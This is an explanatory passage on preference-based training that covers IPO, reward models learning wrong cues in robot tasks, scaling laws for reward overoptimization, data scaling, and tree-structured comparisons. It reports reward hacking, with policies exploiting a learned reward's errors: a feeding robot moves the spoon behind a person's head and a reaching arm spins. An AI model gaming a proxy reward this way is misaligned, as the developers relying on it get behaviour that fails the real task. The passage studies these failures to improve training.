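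IPO prevents runaway margins but doesn't make up for missing comparisons. In the three-answer example with $\beta$ at 1, its loss is zero whenever A is 2.75 times as likely as B, even if the policy answers C 99% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that their loss has infinitely many solutions when the data leaves out an answer, and Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers lose probability under IPO too. The experiments in the IPO paper used only three or four possible actions, so they illustrate the argument but don't show how much IPO helps a language model.

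### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

A reward model fitted to narrow comparisons can rely on a wrong cue, like the driving network that braked when the brake light was on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons that software labelled according to the true reward. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

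| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached from in front. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres from the mouth, with positive numbers in front and negative numbers behind. If every recorded position is zero or above, "closer to zero is better" and "lower is better" rank every pair of positions the same way. The reward model learned something like "lower is better", and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 124, so the failure came from the reward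 rather than the training algorithm.

In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to reach for a target instead folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the comparisons didn't teach it to penalize a folded arm that was spinning fast. Hiding irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved the policy. Across the experiments, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reliably predict how well the policy performed, and sometimes a more accurate reward model led to a worse policy.

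Fifty thousand comparisons did not protect against this, because the held-out pairs had the same gaps as the training pairs. A few comparisons between a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head would have helped more than thousands more with the spoon in front of the head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

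### Optimising a learned reward too far

Even without one clear wrong cue, a reward model makes errors, and training a policy to maximise its score favours outputs that it wrongly scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

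For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$. To illustrate with invented values, let $a$ be 1 and $b$ be 0.25. The peak is then at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The best of eight already achieves 80% of the peak gain, and by $d = 4$ the entire gain has gone. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

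Part of the shortfall comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. If errors vary as much as true quality does, a letter that scores 2 points above average has a true quality only 1 point above average, on average. But as Gao and colleagues point out, errors this simple would slow the growth of the true reward without reversing it. The reversal must have another cause, such as answers of a kind that the comparisons didn't include.

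With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't improve it. The robots in earlier experiments learned from a few hundred comparisons, but each of their reward models judged only one task, while these had to judge answers to all sorts of instructions. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak true reward.

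DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its answers shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Writing long answers is an obvious way to exploit a judge, but discouraging them didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

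### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with each dataset, which leaves out any loss from optimising too far. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, half the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well and puts the halfway point at about 13,000.

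Their theory explains why growth is so slow. If $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which a fraction $p$ suit any given prompt. The theory assumes that labels give no information about answers outside the set, so the policy can do no better than the best answer in it. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The bound also suggests how far to optimise, since ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL divergence by only about 2.3.

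The theory is a simplification, because real reward models generalise to new answers, and the experiment tested them on new prompts. The experiment also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore reflects the effect of adding prompts as much as the effect of adding labels. Spreading 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might work much better than using 300 on each of two, but the experiment didn't test this.

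### Better generalisation, less variety

Despite these failures, preference-based training can still work better than imitation on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models did better on inputs unlike their training data after reinforcement learning from human feedback than after SFT, but gave less varied answers.

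One likely reason for the loss of variety is that a small $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose two letters are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.3 higher by mistake. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy writes that letter about 20 times as often as the other. A reward model trained on fewer comparisons is likely to make more of these mistakes.

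Imitation also reduces variety, as the fall in entropy during SFT showed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A developer who measures only one kind of variety could miss a loss in the other.

### Choosing what to compare

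Fresh samples help most if the developer collects labels while the policy is still changing. In the three-answer example, if C's probability has risen to 0.4, two new samples will pair C with another answer 48% of the time, and a judge can soon show whether C is any good. Once C has reached 0.99, that happens only 2% of the time, so waiting until the policy has finished training can leave almost nothing to compare.

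On-policy pairs can still be poor ones. Llama itself generated the pairs of refusals that made it less safe. Sampling more answers per request and pairing a refusal with an answer that complies would give DPO a clearer contrast. Contrast seems to matter less for reward models. Shen and colleagues found that training on pairs of dissimilar answers, rather than the same number of random pairs, often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to those with a billion or more.

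It also helps to collect comparisons on varied prompts. Shen and colleagues found that enlarging a dataset usually improved accuracy on similar comparisons, but didn't always help on a broader benchmark and sometimes lowered the score. The proof in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) that more data makes the policy generalise better likewise requires a condition on coverage. Active selection, which Bıyık and colleagues used for robots, can direct labels to gaps in coverage. Tien and colleagues recommend such interactive methods for exposing wrong cues, since a random sample of spoon movements would rarely include one behind the head.

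### Comparing answers that share a beginning

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, changed how the answers are produced. A model usually writes each answer independently. In their method, it writes several openings, continues each one in several ways, and repeats this, so that the answers form a tree. With two branches at each of three stages, a tree holds eight answers. Of the 28 pairs among them, four differ only in the last stage, eight differ from the second stage on, and 16 share only the prompt. A label on one of the first four pairs shows which ending is better after the same opening, which is much more specific than a label on two unrelated answers.

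The researchers collected about 20,000 pairs of each kind for three tasks and used GPT-4 to label them. They trained reward models on the pairs and used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared the results.

| Task | Tree-trained model beats the SFT model | Independently trained model beats the SFT model | Tree-trained beats independently trained |
|---|---|---|---|
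| Conversation | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| School mathematics | 65% | 57% | 63% |
| Summarising dialogues | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Average | 70% | 62% | 65% |

The trees also cut the average length of text to judge per answer by 21%, because labellers can skip the shared opening, although the length hardly changed for summaries. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 4 to 512 answers for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models kept improving as the number of answers grew if the reward model was trained on trees. With the other reward model, extra answers helped little, so it was apparently worse at telling good answers apart.

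GPT-4 was both labeller and judge, which could favour whichever reward model matched its preferences more closely, but a check against ground-truth labels led to the same conclusion. The theory behind the method predicts that a tree has an advantage only for diverse tasks with limited data, and that independent answers work better in some other conditions. The experiment used 20,000 pairs per task, so it doesn't show how well a tree would work with 200.

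The method may also work better for training reward models than for DPO. Answers that share a long opening are likely to be similar in the way that made preferred answers lose probability in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants to use DPO on a tree should probably start with pairs that branch early, and check during training that the preferred answers aren't becoming less likely.
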